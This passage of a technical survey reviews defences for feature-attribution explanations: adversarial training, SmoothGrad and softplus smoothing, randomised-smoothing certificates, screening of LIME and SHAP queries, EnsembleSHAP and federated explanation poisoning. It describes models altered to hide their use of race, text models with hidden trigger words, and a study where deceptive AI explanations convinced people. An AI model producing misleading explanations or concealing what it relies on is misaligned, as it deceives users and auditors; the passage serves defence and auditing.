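Noppel asks whether explanation penalties are worth their cost at all. His experiments use ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and explain them with Grad-CAM. They compare three standard forms of adversarial training (PGD-AT, TRADES and MART) with versions that also train on attacks against the explanation. The extended version of PGD-AT minimises

$$\ell(\tilde{x}, y; \theta) + \lambda\, D\big(g_\theta(\tilde{x}),\, g_{\hat\theta}(x)\big),$$

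where $\tilde{x}$ is the attacked image and $\hat\theta$ are the weights before this extra training. The penalty thus ties the attacked map to the map that the original network gave for the clean image. Noppel shows that FAR reduces to the same method when one applies it to Grad-CAM.

One test attack tried to turn the explanation map into a square without changing the prediction. It never succeeded against the three standard methods, none of which had trained on attacks against explanations. It succeeded on at least 99% of images against extended PGD-AT, which had trained on attacks that preserve the prediction. CRC and a version of Chen and colleagues' method adapted to Grad-CAM also failed to stop it, while extended TRADES mostly resisted it.

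| Defence | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|
| PGD-AT, MART, TRADES | 91 to 96 |
| CRC | 120 |
| Extended versions of the three | 589 to 607 |
| Chen and colleagues' method, adapted | 612 |

Noppel concludes that the extra effort currently brings little or no benefit. The experiments support this for Grad-CAM on small images, with two reservations. First, the extended versions usually kept higher accuracy on clean images, often above 80%, so the standard methods gained some of their stability by losing accuracy. Second, the standard methods were trained for ten epochs, but the extended ones for only a few, and Noppel acknowledges that the search for good settings failed for most of the extended versions on prediction-preserving attacks.

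The pattern of failures suggests that training on prediction-preserving attacks does little because the network already classifies the attacked images correctly, so the prediction loss adds almost nothing to its robustness. Extended PGD-AT did resist the square when it trained on attacks that changed the prediction. Most of the protection seems to come from learning to classify attacked images correctly, at least for Grad-CAM. The large gains from IG-SUM-NORM on clothing images suggest that a penalty can add more for integrated gradients.

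### Judging a claimed defence

A fair attack must be tuned to the network it targets. Noppel searched for new attack settings for each network and ran each attack for 500 steps. Accuracy under attack levelled off quickly, but the forged map kept improving until at least 200 steps, so an attack just long enough to test predictions can make explanations look safer than they are. Random perturbations are weaker still, so *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) adds a gradient-based search at the same radius as its random test.

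The test should also include an explanation method that the training didn't use. SSR penalises only the curvature of the loss, yet it also stabilised integrated gradients, which suggests that it changed the network itself. The attention maps of transformers and the mixed ImageNet results show that stability doesn't always carry over to other methods. A developer who will show users Grad-CAM maps therefore needs results for Grad-CAM, even if the penalty stabilised the gradient.

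Stable maps are not useful if they are all alike. A penalty that compares two maps from the network being trained, as in Noppel's adaptation of Chen and colleagues' method, is zero if every image gets the same map. Swapping in softplus after training produced perfectly stable gradient maps on the ResNet-50, but the network's accuracy was 10%, which is chance for ten classes. Noppel checks whether the maps have collapsed by measuring how far the clean maps have moved from those of the original network. This detects a collapse, but it also penalises a network when training corrects a fault such as relying on the background, because its maps should then change.

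Comparing the defended network's maps for unrelated images avoids this problem. If the maps of an image and its attacked copy correlate at 0.90, but the maps of two unrelated images already correlate at 0.85, the defence has achieved very little. The defended network then needs a faithfulness test, because maps that differ between images can still be wrong.

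## Smoothing, combining and certifying explanations

Someone who can't retrain a network can still defend its explanations by averaging them over noisy inputs, smoothing the bends in the network's activation functions or combining several explanation methods. Averaging also makes it possible to prove limits on what an attacker can do to the explanations.

### Averaging over noisy inputs

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, noticed that a network's partial derivatives can fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person. They therefore average the gradient map over $n$ noisy copies of the image:

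$$\hat{g}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x + \epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

They recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the image's range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 noisy copies. They judged the maps by eye, so their results show that the maps look cleaner, not that they are more faithful or harder to attack.

Averaging can help with a rippled function such as $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.01\sin(200x_2)$. The second component of its gradient is $2\cos(200x_2)$, and averaging this component over Gaussian noise in $x_2$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies it by $e^{-(200\sigma)^2/2}$.

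| Standard deviation of the noise | Second component at $x_2 = 0$ | Top feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | $x_2$ |
| 0.005 | 1.21 | $x_2$ |
| 0.01 | 0.27 | $x_1$ |
| 0.02 | 0.0007 | $x_1$ |

With a standard deviation of 0.01, the second component ranges from −0.27 to 0.27 instead of −2 to 2, so $x_1$ ranks first everywhere. The input change that turned the plain gradient by 63 degrees turns the averaged one by only 15. These figures are for exact averages, and an average over a small sample can differ noticeably from them. The standard error is about 0.2 with 50 copies but 0.44 with ten, and with ten $x_2$ would rank first in roughly one run in twenty.

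The ripples cancel only if one averages the signed scores. Averaging their absolute values gives $(1, 1.27)$ and averaging their squares gives $(1, 2)$, so both rank $x_2$ first. Taking the variance gives $x_1$ a score of zero. The squared and variance versions of SmoothGrad were the ones that did well when Hooker and colleagues retrained networks without the top-scored pixels, so success on that test doesn't imply a stable ranking.

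Noise also pushes pixels outside their valid range. A black pixel falls below zero in half of the copies, and the network's behaviour on such inputs has little to do with real images. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes much of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to these samples and adapts the sampling to avoid them. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) lists two variants that add noise to the network's weights. NoiseGrad perturbs only the weights, while FusionGrad also perturbs the input.

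In *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, Wang and colleagues draw the noise from a uniform distribution instead. On the rippled function, a range exactly one ripple wide makes the second component zero. A slightly wider range, with the same standard deviation as before (0.01), makes it −0.18 at $x_2 = 0$, where the true slope is 2.

They also prove that, with Gaussian noise, the SmoothGrad map changes by at most $2F/\sigma^2$ per unit of distance if the model's output never exceeds $F$ in absolute value. For the ripple alone, $F$ is 0.01 and this limit is 200. The actual maximum is 54, compared with 400 before smoothing.

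The limit is much less informative for images. For a class probability with $\sigma = 0.15$, it is 89. But smoothing also keeps the gradient of a probability shorter than 2.7, so two such gradients cannot differ by more than 5.3. The limit therefore adds no information once two images are more than 0.06 apart. Changing every colour value of a 224 by 224 photograph by 1/255 moves it a distance of 1.5.

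Experiments are more informative. Wang and colleagues ran the top-$k$ attack against each method separately, using 50 copies for the smoothed maps. The table gives averages over attack budgets from 2 to 16 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, and higher values mean more stable maps.

| Images | Measure | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad | Uniform averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
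| ImageNet | Top-1,000 intersection | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | Spearman | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | Top-20 intersection | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | Spearman | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

Both kinds of averaging help on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, SmoothGrad has the lowest rank correlation of the four. The 0.98 for uniform averaging looks like an anomaly, because uniform averaging scores close to the unsmoothed map on the other measures. The attacks ran for only 50 steps, and Noppel found that forged maps can keep improving for at least 200, so all of these figures may be too favourable.

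### Replacing ReLU with softplus

Dombrowski and colleagues smooth the network instead of the input. They keep the trained weights but replace every ReLU with a softplus, with $\beta$ around 1, when computing the explanation. Their bound on how fast the gradient map changes with the input is proportional to $\beta$, so a smaller $\beta$ smooths the softplus more and reduces the bound.

For a single neuron, they prove that replacing ReLU with softplus is equivalent to averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The gradient of $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability that $z$ plus the noise is positive. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, which closely resembles a Gaussian, this probability is exactly the slope of the softplus. In the earlier example $x_1 + 0.1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, moving $x_2$ from −0.05 to 0.05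 makes its score jump from 0 to 0.1. With softplus at $\beta = 10$, the score goes from 0.038 to 0.062, and SmoothGrad gives the same values with logistic noise of standard deviation 0.18.

The proof doesn't extend to deeper networks, though Dombrowski and colleagues found that softplus and SmoothGrad give similar-looking maps there. Softplus needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy of the input.

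SmoothGrad maps, like softplus maps, were much harder to manipulate than plain maps, even when the attack targeted them directly. The evidence is stronger for SmoothGrad because the attacks on it ran as long as those on plain maps and took larger steps. SmoothGrad used only ten noisy copies of each input in this test.

### Averaging over several methods

Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, scale the maps from LRP, guided backpropagation and the gradient so that each sums to one, then average them. They justify this with an identity from statistics. If $E_1, \dots, E_J$ are the maps, $\bar{E}$ is their average and $\hat{E}$ is the true explanation, then

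$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \|E_j - \hat{E}\|^2 = \|\bar{E} - \hat{E}\|^2 + \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \|E_j - \bar{E}\|^2.$$

The average map is therefore never further from the truth than a typical single map, although the best single map may be closer. This argument assumes that all the methods estimate the same quantity. For the product function $x_1x_2$ at $(2, 3)$, the scaled gradient is $(0.6, 0.4)$ and the scaled integrated gradients are $(0.5, 0.5)$. Both results are correct, but they measure different quantities, so their average, $(0.55, 0.45)$, is not the correct value of either.

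The identity also doesn't cover attacks, so Rieger and Hansen tested those on 100 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16. They first made images to fool one explanation method, then applied another method to them. Images made to forge the guided backpropagation map usually changed the LRP map much less. A defender could therefore benefit from keeping the choice of method secret.

They then let the attacker know all three methods and attack the average itself. The attacker tried to make each explanation match the map of another photograph, and the table shows how much closer to that map the attack brought it. Zero would mean the attack had no effect.

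| Method | Gain in correlation with the target | Gain in top-10% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Average of the first three | 0.54 | 0.24 |

In another test, the attacker tried to blank out the centre of the map. This removed 94% to 99% of the score there for single methods and 86% for their average. Averaging makes these attacks harder, but they still largely succeed.

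The protection may also be weaker than it looks. The attack on the average changed the images less (a mean squared change of 0.0013) than the other attacks did (0.0027 to 0.0110). Rieger and Hansen take this as a sign of robustness, but the attack had no fixed perturbation budget, so it may have stopped too early.

### Testing which scores survive noise

An averaged map doesn't show which of its scores are reliable. Gan and colleagues address this with the Median Test for Feature Attribution (MeTFA), which works with any attribution method. It runs the chosen method on $N$ noisy copies of the input and tests whether each feature's median score is above a threshold $h$.

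If a feature's median score were at or below $h$, its score in each copy would have at most a 50% chance of being above $h$. With ten copies, the chance of nine or more scores above $h$ would be at most 11/1,024, or 1.1%, and the chance of eight or more would be at most 5.5%. At the usual 5% level, a feature therefore needs at least nine of its ten scores above $h$ to count as significantly important. The same test in reverse finds significantly unimportant features, and the rest stay undecided. Gan and colleagues choose $h$ for each image by splitting the scores into a high and a low group.

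The 5% level applies to each pixel separately. If every median in a 224 by 224 image were exactly at the threshold, about 540 of the 50,176 pixels would still pass by chance.

MeTFA can also produce a smoothed map by averaging each feature's scores after dropping the most extreme ones. On the rippled function at $x_2 = 0$, with noise of 0.01, the second component has a median of 0.52 and a mean of 0.27, so $x_1$ again ranks first. On photographs, MeTFA cut the standard deviation of RISE scores under random noise from 0.116 to about 0.05. For gradient maps, most of the benefit comes from averaging itself, since MeTFA's standard deviation was only 2% to 11% lower than SmoothGrad's.

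Gan and colleagues report that MeTFA also helps against attacks that change the explanation but keep the prediction, and against attacks that change the prediction but keep the explanation, even when the attacker adapts to it. The statistical guarantee doesn't cover these attacks, because it only bounds how well ten samples represent the noisy neighbourhood of one image, and an attacker changes the image, which shifts the whole neighbourhood.

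### From averages to certificates

A certificate limits how much an average can change when its neighbourhood moves. The idea comes from randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues used in 2019 to certify predictions. Suppose a feature scores 1 on a noisy copy if it is among the top features there and 0 otherwise, and let $p$ be its average score. If an attacker moves the image by a Euclidean distance $\delta$, the new average $p'$ satisfies

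$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \delta/\sigma\big) \le p' \le \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \delta/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. The limits hold for any network and any explanation method, because they depend only on how much the two clouds of noise overlap.

In 2019, Levine and colleagues used this principle to build the first certificate for attributions. They keep only the largest gradient scores on each noisy copy, average the results, and prove a lower limit on top-$k$ intersection. Suppose one feature has an average of 0.9 and another 0.2, and the attacker can move the image by at most half the noise's standard deviation. The first average can't fall below 0.78 and the second can't rise above 0.37, so the first feature still ranks above the second. Counting the features that must stay in the top $k$ gives the guarantee. Anani, Lorenz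 and colleagues (2025) report in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* that Liu and colleagues later tightened this limit and extended it to other ways of measuring the perturbation.

*Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (Wang and Kong, 2024) averages attribution maps over points drawn uniformly from a region around the input, and certifies a minimum cosine similarity between the averaged maps before and after the input is perturbed. The guarantee again relies on the overlap between the regions around the two inputs. In high dimensions, shifting a ball by half the per-coordinate standard deviation of its points leaves about 80% of its volume shared with the original, so at most about a fifth of the average can change.

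Without using noise, Lin and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much attributions based on removing features can change when the input moves. The simplest case is occlusion, which scores a feature by $f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$, the fall in output when a fixed baseline replaces it. If the model's steepest slope is $L$, moving the input by $\delta$ changes each of the two outputs by at most $L\delta$, so the score changes by at most $2L\delta$. This limit doesn't depend on curvature, because the score uses the function's values and not its slopes. On the rippled function with a zero baseline, the score of $x_2$ is $0.01\sin(200x_2)$, which never exceeds 0.01. For a deep network, though, $L$ can be so large that the limit rules out very little.

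### Certifying single pixels

A guarantee that at least 60% of the top pixels will stay on top doesn't tell a doctor which pixels those are. Anani and colleagues therefore certify each pixel separately, in five steps:

1. Binarise the map. The top $K$% of pixels get a 1 and the rest get a 0.
2. Add Gaussian noise to the image many times, by default 100, and compute a binarised map for each copy.
3. Count the votes. For each pixel, record how many maps gave it a 1 and how many a 0.
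4. Turn the majority's share of the votes into a lower bound on its true probability, allowing for sampling error. If the bound is above a threshold $\tau$, certify the pixel as important or unimportant. Otherwise leave it undecided.
5. Compute the radius within which the certificate holds, $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$.

With noise of 0.25 and a lower bound of 0.9, the radius is $0.25 \times 1.28 = 0.32$. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the noisy images with a vote of 1 from those with a vote of 0. If 90% of the noisy images have a vote of 1, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations away, and the attacker must move the image that far to tie the vote. Anani and colleagues use noise of 0.15 and a threshold of 0.75 for all pixels, which gives a radius of 0.10.

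The number of samples limits how high $\tau$ can go. With $\tau = 0.75$ and an allowed error probability of 0.1%, a single pixel needs at least 89 of 100 votes, and more if the guarantee must hold for every pixel at once. With $\tau = 0.95$, even a unanimous vote isn't enough, because a pixel with a true probability of 0.95 would get all 100 votes 0.6% of the time, more than the allowed 0.1%. In the paper's tests, the certified share fell to zero at that threshold.

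According to the theorem behind the method, a certified pixel keeps its label everywhere within the radius. This claim is slightly too strong, because the label is only guaranteed to keep a majority of the vote, and that majority may fall below the certification threshold. For example, a pixel with 76% of the vote passes the threshold, but moving the image by 0.09 could reduce its share to 54%, and the method would then leave it undecided. An attacker within the radius can't turn an important pixel into an unimportant one, but can still remove it from the certified map.

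Anani and colleagues compared 12 methods on five ImageNet networks by their share of certified pixels. When the methods scored individual pixels, RISE had the highest share, followed by LRP. The other backpropagation methods, including the gradient and integrated gradients, had almost none. All methods had higher shares when they scored the coarse grid of the network's last layer instead. On ResNet-18, the gradient and guided backpropagation had the highest shares there, but their maps were nearly constant grids that carried no information about the image.

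A high share can also come from pixels certified as unimportant, so two more tests are needed. One places four photographs in a grid and checks whether the certified pixels lie in the photograph that shows the explained class. The other deletes certified pixels and tracks the network's confidence. RISE and LRP gave the best balance across all three tests. The constant grids also caused steep falls in confidence, although they were no better than chance at finding the right photograph. These falls were probably due to the damage from scattered holes.

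The amount of computation depends on the explanation method, because every vote requires a complete explanation. For the gradient, 100 votes take 100 forward and backward passes. Their version of RISE uses 6,000 masks per map, so certifying the map for one photograph takes 600,000 passes through the network. They tested only 100 photographs because of the computing time.

### What smoothing does to faithfulness

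Smoothing can improve stability and faithfulness together, as it did for Yeh and colleagues' gradient maps of handwritten digits.

The rippled function at $x_2 = 0$ shows why. Suppose the changes of interest are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in $x_2$. The plain slope of 2 predicts large changes in output that don't happen, so its infidelity is 0.00034, compared with 0.00004 for the smoothed slope of 0.27. No other slope has lower infidelity, because SmoothGrad is exactly the least-squares fit when the changes have the same distribution as its noise. This fits a result by Agarwal and colleagues, which Gan and colleagues cite, that SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME converge to the same explanation.

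The ranking reverses for much smaller changes. When the changes have a standard deviation of 0.001, the plain slope's infidelity is about a thousandth of the smoothed slope's. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes SmoothGrad as a slightly less precise local attribution than the gradient. The noise level should therefore match the size of change the user cares about, rather than be chosen to make the map look as clean as possible.

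Results on photographs are mixed. Gan and colleagues subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score, so higher is better. MeTFA lowered the difference for RISE, from 0.40 to 0.37, and for Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, from 0.47 to 0.43, but raised it from 0.24 to 0.28 for a third method. When they evaluated the same maps on noisy copies of the images, MeTFA raised the score every time, from 0.38 to 0.85 for RISE. These figures are hard to interpret because the metric divides by the network's confidence in the whole noisy image. Some of the insertion scores are above 1, which suggests that low confidence inflated them.

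A deeper objection is that a smoothed map explains a different function. Rieger and Hansen think softplus replacement defeats the purpose, because the explanation then comes from a different network than the decision. The softplus network may also perform badly. When Mehrpanah and colleagues swapped softplus into a trained ResNet-50, its accuracy fell to chance. Anyone who uses this defence should at least check that the softplus network makes the same prediction as the original.

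The objection also applies to SmoothGrad. Wang and colleagues prove that a SmoothGrad map is the exact gradient of a blurred model, whose output at each input is the original model's output averaged over noisy copies of that input. The blurred version of the rippled function is $x_1 + 0.00135\sin(200x_2)$. Its gradient is a good guide to the effect of input changes of 0.01 or more. But a security tester looking for tiny input changes that could change a decision needs to know about the steep slopes that the blurring hides.

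One solution is to use the smoothed model for the prediction too. Randomised smoothing does this by taking a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. Wang and colleagues, in their 2021 paper on attributions at the decision boundary, use SmoothGrad as the gradient map of such a classifier. The explanation and the prediction then come from closely related functions, but each prediction takes many passes through the network, and heavy noise reduces accuracy.

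Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, aim to reduce that loss. They criticise earlier certificates for needing heavily smoothed classifiers and still giving conservative guarantees. They instead estimate "soft stability", which is how often the prediction stays the same when random extra features are revealed alongside those the explanation selected. This needs only mild smoothing and works with any attribution method. However, if the guarantee covers 95% of random additions, an attacker can still look for one in the remaining 5%.

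### What a certificate leaves uncovered

The certified radius is far smaller than the changes made by attacks in the literature. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, a radius of 0.10 covers a change of one level out of 255 in about 650 of a photograph's 150,528 colour values. Changing every value by 8 levels, a common budget for attacks, moves the image a distance of about 12. Certifying that distance at the same threshold would require noise with a standard deviation 18 times the whole pixel range, which would completely obscure the picture.

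The certificate applies only to the map produced by the majority vote over noisy copies. If a hospital's software certifies that map but displays an ordinary gradient map, the doctor has no guarantee about the displayed map. The certificate also does not show that the explanation is right, since a method that always returned the same map would have every pixel certified at any radius. It does not protect against tampering with the model or the explanation method.

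Pixel-level certificates also hold whatever the model predicts, so they can help an attacker who wants to change the diagnosis but keep the old map. In *EnsembleSHAP*, Wang and Jia (2026) note that earlier theory largely covers attacks that keep the prediction, and offer a guarantee for attacks that change the prediction while keeping the explanation.

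## When the model or the data may have been altered

The tests described so far change an input and compare the explanations before and after. They assume the model itself has not been tampered with, which is reasonable for someone who trained it. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system, or a regulator that inspects one, also has to consider that the supplier may be hiding something. Someone can change a model so that its explanations are misleading but it remains as accurate as before. Altered data can also distort explanations, and an attacker can change a prediction while keeping its explanation the same.

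Tests on inputs can miss these alterations. If a model's explanations hide its use of race in the same way for every applicant, they may still be stable. The deletion and infidelity metrics can also fail, because they query the model with artificial inputs, which a system designed to mislead may treat differently from real ones.

Misleading explanations can also arise without bad intent. Some developers train networks to give explanations that experts consider right, such as ones that favour the object over the background. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that this closely resembles deliberate tampering. They ask whether such a network has learned to ignore the background or only to leave it out of the explanation.

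### Keeping LIME and SHAP close to real data

LIME and SHAP explain a model's predictions using its outputs on artificial records. Some of these records describe people who couldn't exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Several defences make the records more realistic, and Baniecki and Biecek report that these defences made LIME or SHAP harder to fool. Most of the experiments used tables of data about credit, criminal defendants or local crime rates.

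Ghalebikesabi and colleagues fill in SHAP's missing features with values from records similar to the one being explained, instead of from the whole dataset. This requires enough similar records and a sensible measure of similarity. It also means that a person is compared with similar people rather than with the average person, which can change the scores. Suppose a lender's model subtracts 20 points from everyone in one ethnic group, which makes up half of all applicants. Ordinary SHAP gives a member of that group a score of −10 for ethnicity, because the average applicant loses 10 points. If all of the applicant's nearest neighbours belong to the same group, the neighbourhood version gives a score of 0. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, add that it is unclear whether this version keeps SHAP's usual properties.

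Shrotri and colleagues let the user specify which altered records LIME may use. A large difference between explanations made with and without these constraints is a warning sign. But an expert has to write the constraints, and Carmichael and Scheirer note that the method needs discrete data. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja use data generators to produce realistic records for both LIME and SHAP. Their explanations depend on the quality of the generator, which is likely to be worst for unusual applicants.

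Blesch and colleagues fill in the features SHAP leaves out with knockoffs, which are synthetic copies that can be swapped with the originals without changing the statistical relationships among the features. The altered records therefore stay plausible. Baniecki and Biecek call the defence effective but list only one dataset for it, of credit applications. The defence requires a good model of how the features vary together, and it fails when one feature is fully determined by the others. The knockoff must then equal the original, so swapping them changes nothing and the feature gets a score of zero, even if the model relies only on that feature.

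### Screening the explainer's queries

Carmichael and Scheirer keep LIME and SHAP as they are and check the system's answers to them. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect real records and the system's decisions on them.
2. For each artificial record, find the most similar real ones and compare the decisions. If the system refused nine of the ten most similar applicants but approves the artificial one, the answer looks abnormal.
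3. Compare the abnormality of the artificial records with that of the real ones. A large overall difference suggests that the system treats the two differently.
4. Discard the abnormal answers and compute the explanation from the rest.

The auditor needs only the system's final decisions, not its probabilities or weights. The method assumes that the provider doesn't know which explainer the auditor uses or when the audit takes place.

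In tests on credit, criminal justice and crime data, screening detected the hidden behaviour and exposed the features that the system was built to conceal. Baniecki and Biecek describe a model that predicted violent crime from the percentage of white residents. Under attack, SHAP ranked an unrelated feature higher. After screening, the percentage of white residents came first again, although Baniecki and Biecek call the recovery partial. The models in these tests followed simple rules, and a dependence spread over many features would probably be harder to recover.

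The screening is also less reliable near a decision boundary, where even a model that hasn't been manipulated treats similar people differently. Discarding the model's answers there removes much of the evidence about what changes its decision. The cut-off is a percentile of the scores for real records, so at 5% the method flags one real record in 20 even when nothing is wrong. A provider who knew about the screening would be harder to catch.

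A more radical solution, *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026), sends the system no new queries and uses only predictions the system has already made. It fits one additive model to the whole dataset while hiding random features, so that the model learns to estimate the system's output from the remaining features. A feature's score measures how much its value should change that estimate.

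The paper calls the method invulnerable to the attacks that affect other explainers. This is plausible for attacks that depend on artificial queries. However, the scores measure association rather than use, and the method can even score information that the model never received, which the paper counts as an advantage. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a high score for ethnicity that the model uses it.

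### Projecting explanations onto the data

Gradients don't depend on artificial records, so they need a different defence. Noppel and Wressnegger describe tangent space projection, which relies on the fact that real data usually vary in far fewer directions than there are features. It keeps the part of the explanation that lies along those directions and discards the rest. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the directions in which the data vary near $x$, the projected gradient is

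$$g(x) = UU^\top \nabla f(x).$$

If altering a model leaves its outputs unchanged everywhere on the surface formed by the real data, its slopes along that surface also stay the same. An explanation that projects the gradient onto the directions along the surface is therefore unchanged too. The evaluator can estimate these directions from the data alone.

For example, suppose two features are equal in every real record. The models $f(x) = x_1$ and $f(x) = x_2$ then agree on all real data, but their gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Projecting either gradient onto the direction in which the data vary gives $(0.5, 0.5)$. The projection removes the difference that a dishonest supplier could exploit, but it also hides which feature the model uses. An auditor may want to know this if $x_1$ is income and $x_2$ is a stand-in for ethnicity.

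The guarantee also holds only if the two models' outputs agree exactly. Outputs can stay within 0.01 of each other while the slopes differ greatly, as with the rippled function, and the projection would not remove ripples along the data surface. The directions are hard to estimate for photographs, and a tampered dataset would make the estimates wrong. Noppel and Wressnegger call the method effective against altered models but give no measurements.

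### A guarantee when the prediction changes

An attacker can change a model's prediction while keeping the old explanation. To defend against this, the user needs an explanation that points to whatever the attacker changed. EnsembleSHAP, by Wang and Jia, provides such explanations for one kind of model, and they describe it as the first provable defence against these attacks.

The model has to be a random subspace ensemble. A base model classifies many copies of the input, each keeping only $k$ of the $d$ features, and the majority decides. The importance of feature $i$ for the winning class $\hat{y}$ is

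$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{d}\Pr\big(h(z) = \hat{y} \mid i \in z\big),$$

where $z$ is a random set of $k$ features and $h(z)$ is the base model's vote on it. In words, it is the share of votes for $\hat{y}$ among the copies that contain the feature, divided by $d$. The scores add up to the ensemble's overall vote share for $\hat{y}$. They reuse votes that the ensemble has already cast, so they take almost no extra computation. Running SHAP or LIME on the whole ensemble could take over a million passes through the base model.

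The guarantee holds because an attacker can change only the votes of copies that contain an altered feature. In the simplest case, $k = 1$ and each word casts one vote. Suppose a ten-word review has eight votes for "positive" and two for "negative". Changing three words could at best produce a tie, so the attacker must alter at least four words whose votes switch to "negative". With four switched, six words have the highest possible score for "negative" and the other four have zero, so an explanation that lists the top six must include all four altered words.

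For larger $k$, Wang and Jia prove that the altered features' scores for the new class must rise by at least $\Delta/2k$ in total, where $\Delta$ is the original class's lead in the vote. Unaltered features' scores can also rise, but only through copies that they share with altered features, which limits the increase. Comparing the two limits gives the minimum number of altered features among the top $e$. The guarantee is stronger when the ensemble was confident, the attacker can change few features, each copy keeps a small share of the features, and the scores for the new class were fairly even before the attack.

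The test used images, and each copy kept 5% of the patches. The explanation contained the top 5% of patches, and the table shows the average share of altered patches that the explanation was guaranteed to include.

| Images | Accuracy of the ensemble | One altered patch | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72% | 90% | 77% | 64% |
| ImageNette | 94% | 96% | 89% | 84% |
| ImageNet-100 | 70% | 86% | 74% | 63% |

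These averages appear to include images that no such attack could make the model misclassify. Each patch is in only 5% of the copies, so changing one patch can't overturn a lead of more than 10 percentage points. The rates may be much lower for images on which an attack could succeed.

Wang and Jia also tested EnsembleSHAP's scores on text, using a base model trained to respond to hidden trigger words. On film reviews with three trigger words each, EnsembleSHAP's top five words included 89% of the triggers, compared with 49% for Shapley values. However, the Shapley values explained the base model, while EnsembleSHAP explained the ensemble that made the decision.

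A user can't calculate the guarantee for a suspicious image, because the formula requires the votes on the unaltered original. The explanation also always includes the same number of patches, whether or not the image was attacked. With 256 patches, the top 5% is about 13, so if an attacker changed one, the user still has to pick it out from a dozen unaltered ones.

### Poisoned explanations in federated learning

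In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Hospitals, for example, can keep their scans and send only model updates to a central server. If they also share summaries of their explanations, a dishonest participant can send a false summary.

*Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence called xFedAlign. Each participant trains a small stand-in for the shared model and averages the stand-in's attributions for each class. The participant keeps the highest scores, limits their size, adds a little noise and sends them to the server, which takes the median for each feature. If five hospitals report scores of 0.29, 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.95 for the same feature, the median is 0.31, while the mean would be 0.43. The participants then adjust their stand-ins so that their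 explanations move towards this consensus.

In tests with eight participants and images of handwritten digits, poisoning changed 12% of the top 128 pixels with xFedAlign and 23% with each of the other methods. When the participants had different mixes of digits, it changed 16% with xFedAlign and 23% to 25% with the others. But two of the other methods share no explanations, and they did no better or worse than one that averages them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the median's effect.

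Adjusting towards the consensus changes only the stand-ins, not the shared model, so the explanations can become more alike without any change in what the model uses. A hospital with unusual patients may also have good reason to differ from the consensus. The privacy proof assumes that the server sees only the average of the summaries, but the server cannot calculate a median from that average.

A median also offers no protection once dishonest participants are a majority. Wasif and colleagues acknowledge that stopping stronger attackers requires further defences, and that consistent explanations aren't necessarily fair or faithful.

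### When the provider writes the explanation

All these defences assume that the evaluator computes the explanation, or at least trusts whoever does. A loan applicant usually sees only what the lender chooses to show. Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, tested whether people could be misled in this position. They altered Grad-CAM explanations for a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, and asked people whether the model's prediction was correct. Baniecki and Biecek count 3,500 answers from 140 people, or 25 each, and report that the altered explanations deceived many of them. (The paper's abstract gives 200 participants.)

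The participants could read the review and judge its tone for themselves. A patient cannot check a scan this way, so altered explanations might work even better on patients. But the participants had little at stake, and a doctor might look more carefully.

A larger experiment supports the general worry, though with written explanations instead of scores. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024)

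 collected 23,840 ratings of news headlines from 1,192 people, before and after they saw an AI system's verdict. In this 2024 experiment, some people saw only a false verdict, while others also saw an explanation for it that the language model GPT-3 had written. As the title says, deceptive systems that explained themselves were more convincing than honest ones. But a written explanation can invent facts, which a list of scores can't do, so the result may not carry over to attributions.

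Software can sometimes detect altered explanations better than people can. Schneider and colleagues trained a classifier on explanations labelled as honest or altered, and it detected even minor alterations with over 80% accuracy. The labelling requires someone who knows both the subject and the model. Their other method needs no labels. It trains several stand-in models on the system's published decisions and checks whether the system's published explanations differ unusually from those of the stand-ins. This can detect inconsistencies, but it depends on choosing stand-ins that resemble the real model.

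They also prove that some lies can't be detected without outside knowledge. If a system always calls cats dogs and dogs cats, with matching explanations, it looks exactly like an honest model that learned the labels the other way round. Their second result is more useful to an auditor. If an explanation always gives gender a score of zero, but two applications that differ only in gender get different decisions, the explanation must be leaving out gender's effect.

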